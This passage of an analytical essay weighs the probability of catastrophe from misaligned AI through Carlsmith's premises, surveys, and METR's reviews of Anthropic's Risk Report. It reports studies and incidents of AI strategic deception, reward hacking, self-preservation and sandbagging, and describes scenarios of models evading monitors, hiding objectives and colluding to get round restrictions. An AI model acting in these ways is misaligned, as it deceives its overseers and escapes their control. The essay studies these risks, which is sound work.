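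Governments could prepare for that outcome without settling the argument about Sable. According to Hermes, the CNAS report recommends making people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm they cause. It also recommends a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, in which companies and researchers cooperated against a worm that had infected millions of computers. That group succeeded mainly by blocking the internet addresses from which the worm was meant to receive instructions, and many computers stayed infected for years. An agent that carries its own model doesn't need such instructions, so defenders would have to find the individual copies.

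## How likely rogue AI is, and on what evidence

Carlsmith's six premises allow anyone to calculate a probability of catastrophe instead of just asserting one. In 2021 Carlsmith multiplied these figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That gives about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

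His lowest figures, 40 per cent each, are for Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment. On Alignment difficulty, he reasoned that a developer only needs a system that won't seek power in the circumstances it meets, and he thought that penalising visible power-seeking in training might help a lot with this. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. On Disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from humanity permanently losing power.

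Each row after the first in this table changes two of his six figures.

| Version | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Powerful agents are certain | 100% | 100% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 10% |
| More pessimistic | 65% | 80% | 80% | 65% | 80% | 95% | 21% |
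| More optimistic | 65% | 80% | 10% | 65% | 10% | 95% | 0.3% |

Someone making the estimate today could put Possibility and Incentives close to 100 per cent, because companies already use AI that plans, hacks and does research, and they compete to build stronger versions. Those two changes would nearly double the final estimate without any new evidence that AI is misaligned.

The pessimist and the optimist agree on four of the six premises, yet the pessimist thinks catastrophe is 64 times as likely. Carlsmith's own high and low figures gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

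### Long chains and vivid stories

Yudkowsky has argued that you can make almost any conclusion look improbable by splitting the argument for it into enough stages. People rarely give a premise a probability of 99 per cent, even when they should. Multiplying ten premises together gives about 35 per cent if each is put at 90 per cent, but about 90 per cent if each is put at 99 per cent.

People also tend to forget that the truth of one premise can make the next more likely. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of three premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Taken separately, each premise has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. But if the first premise is true, alignment is probably hard, which raises the chance of the second to 82 per cent. If both are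 true, the chance of the third is 89 per cent. The correct chance that all three are true is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36 per cent.

Carlsmith knew about both problems. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check because, as he says, he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also replies that someone making a single overall guess can overlook how many things must all go wrong.

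Storytelling can push estimates the other way. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations would happen. The second group gave higher probabilities, although both events happening can't be more likely than a break in relations happening with or without an invasion.

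*AI 2027* is vulnerable to this bias because it describes particular votes, months and weapons. A story with ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, has an 11 per cent chance of being right about all of them. But a story can be wrong about most of its details and right about the ending, since many other paths may lead to the same outcome. Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned about AI.

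There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. A sensible precaution is to estimate the probability both directly and step by step, and to distrust both estimates if they are far apart.

### Estimates that answer different questions

Published estimates are hard to compare because people have answered different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-term questions. Forbes Australia reported Paul Christiano's remarks at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's judgement of the danger from one company's models.

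| Who | When | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | Late 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Other AI researchers in the same survey (median) | Late 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | No limit | 10% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
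| AI specialists (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Carlsmith | May 2022 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk" |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | October 2026 | Catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models | As of July 2026 | Low |

The survey of researchers shows the storytelling bias well. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the 10 per cent estimate for that cause should be no higher than the 5 per cent estimate for all causes involving AI. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning the cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Both the survey and the tournament are also old for this field, and neither reflects what researchers learned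 from the agents of 2026.

Christiano's earlier estimates vary greatly with the outcome he was estimating. In 2023 he gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, but a 46 per cent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The second figure includes disasters without a takeover. His recent phrase "high risk" is harder to interpret, because many people would call a 10 per cent chance of a takeover high, while others would reserve the word for a chance above 50 per cent.

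The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over the 48 years from 2022 to 2070 comes to less than 0.7 per cent for any three years. Christiano clearly means a higher risk than that. He could still agree with Carlsmith about the total if he thinks that most of the danger comes in the few years when AI first becomes capable of a takeover, and that those years are now.

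METR's "low" also doesn't contradict Christiano's "high", because Jurkovic and colleagues considered models that existed in July, while most of Christiano's three-year period will involve models nobody has built yet.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates altogether in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so the numbers are little more than feelings. A forecaster's good record on short-term questions doesn't help much, because nobody can build a record on events that happen once or never.

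With Bommasani, they instead argue for resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their argument doesn't require agreement on a probability, because halving the chance of Disempowerment in Carlsmith's calculation halves the final probability, however high or low it was. But measures such as backups and faster software repairs would do more against agents that cause visible damage than against a misaligned AI that a government trusts.

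### Why METR called the current risk low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic thinks they probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that the models have severe, unknown misalignment across most situations. If misalignment appears only in certain situations, Anthropic expects its safeguards to prevent most catastrophes. The company nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

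Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

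A low rating that depends on limited capabilities goes out of date as those capabilities grow. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had already "saturated", meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

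The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, and the company could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had much wider access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. For the related study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR says much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where seeing the evidence would be most useful.

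Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a poor basis for safety standards. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved a model's aims or just taught it to pass the tests. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators. She admits that transparency has limits. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack didn't publish the prompts they gave to the AI that analysed the transcripts.

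### Grading the experiments

The evidence has grown quickly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises. It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly designed scores, but no public example of one seeking power in a misaligned way. By October 2026, Uuk and colleagues could assess 19 studies on eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control.

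The researchers asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Three of them separately rated each study "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on each question, and the majority rating stood. A single "insufficient" made the study "speculative". Otherwise, mostly "caution" ratings made its finding "weakly" plausible or implausible, and mostly "reasonable" ratings made it "highly" so. The researchers then combined all the studies of a property into one verdict.

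| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Deception had the most support, with seven assessments, while reward hacking had only two. The verdict on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was particularly sensitive to the scoring. Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring "weakly plausible". One difficulty is that a model may describe itself correctly only because it has memorised such descriptions.

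Uuk and colleagues also rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which again describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. A risk could be as high as 50 per cent and still have only weak evidence behind it.

The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results over experiments that found nothing. If so, the evidence as a whole may be weaker than the verdict suggests. No study did well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment, but for the most dangerous properties, it may be impossible to get such evidence responsibly. The most realistic test of whether an AI can escape and survive is to let it try, so the lack of top-grade evidence is a poor reason for reassurance.

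The 2026 incidents involved newer systems than the review covered. They also provide some evidence from more realistic settings than the experiments, at least on reward hacking and on agents that deceive their evaluators. They provide much less evidence on self-preservation, because the agents were mostly trying to complete a task.

### Combining the warning signs

Uuk and colleagues graded each property separately and didn't model how the properties might combine. This matters because a model inclined to do harm but unable to is much less dangerous than one that is also able to. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published a combined score that borrows an idea from criminology, which explains harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak control.

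They divided these three factors into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 sets of tasks. The motives are curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias towards the interests of AI, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). The abilities are acting autonomously, carrying out cyberattacks, and helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The aspects of evading monitors are situational awareness, deception, persuasion, sabotage, and "sandbagging" (performing badly on purpose to hide abilities).

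Multiplying the three factors instead of averaging them can change which model ranks as more dangerous. Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.5 on all three. Multiplying ranks the second model as more dangerous, at 0.125 against 0.08. Averaging would rank the first as more dangerous, at 0.63 against 0.5.

The 400 simulated cases used to test the score covered a model changing itself beyond authorised limits, undermining rival agents, hiding a second objective, or cooperating with other AI systems to get round restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a GPT-4.1 monitor missed it when reading the record afterwards.

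The correlation of 0.84 between score and failure rate comes from only 13 models, so a standard calculation puts its 95 per cent confidence interval at roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the 13 are versions of Qwen, and if similar models fail in similar ways, the interval should be wider still. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

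When Qwen models reasoned before answering, they were more capable and also scored higher for harmful motives. If other models follow this pattern, the factors may rise together, and their product would then grow faster than any one of them. More encouragingly, training and monitoring that targeted a model's particular weaknesses reduced its failures without lowering its general performance.

The framework is useful for comparing models and deciding what to fix first. It doesn't give the probability of a real loss of control, because the researchers designed every scenario around a harmful objective, and nobody knows how often such situations would arise in ordinary use. A newer monitor might also catch cases that GPT-4.1 missed.

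### What past forecasts teach

Most people who forecast AI progress have underestimated it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

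Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. But a few forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

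The Forecasting Research Institute found little relation between how accurate forecasters in the tournament were and how high they estimated long-term risk to be. If people who underestimated AI's abilities had also underestimated the danger, we would expect the more accurate forecasters to have given higher estimates.

This makes sense because forecasts of what AI will be able to do are mostly about Possibility, whereas Alignment difficulty depends on what AI will try to do. Someone can badly misjudge one and be right about the other. Errors about capability still affect the estimate of overall risk, because they change the expected timing. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2045, researchers have 17 fewer years to learn how to align it, and governments have 17 fewer to prepare.

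Predictions about AI's motives have a mixed record. Researchers warned years ago that AI systems would exploit flaws in how people score them, and today's agents often do. Carlsmith expected deception to appear first in simple forms, like the lies children tell, and experiments have since found many examples. But, as Thorstad argues, language models misunderstand what people want far less often than the older stories suggested. Neither side has predicted well enough for us to simply adopt its estimate.

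### The questions that divide high and low estimates

Much of the disagreement about how likely rogue AI is comes from whether people expect good behaviour in today's models to carry over to far more capable ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would. He is still very worried about future models. Someone who agrees with him about every existing model, but expects training to keep working as it does now, will give a much lower estimate of the risk.

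Hubinger illustrates the uncertainty about how hard alignment is with a scale by his colleague Chris Olah. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine, landing on the Moon and solving an extremely hard mathematical problem, to impossible. The right response depends on where alignment falls on this scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic's approach looks good if alignment mainly requires care and operational excellence. If it requires much more, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

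People also disagree about how much time there will be to correct mistakes. Cotra thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be, even over a few months, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce systems capable of overpowering states. With slower progress, people could learn from a series of smaller failures. Carlsmith considered it plausible that such failures would lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and that these might be enough to avert a catastrophe.

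Whether people would act on the warnings is less certain. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that can design vaccines and win elections, but that would seize power if they got the chance. He argues that some people would use them anyway, especially during a pandemic or a war, and that others would follow to avoid falling behind. Cotra reports that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety. This is some evidence that companies respond to warnings, although a much longer delay would be a harder test.

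Finally, people start from different estimates. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies, none of which has ended civilisation, might begin with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species might begin with 30 per cent. Suppose both now see evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first person should move to about 3 per cent and the second to about 56 per cent. Although they agree on how strong the evidence is, the gap between their estimates grows from 29 to about 53 percentage points.
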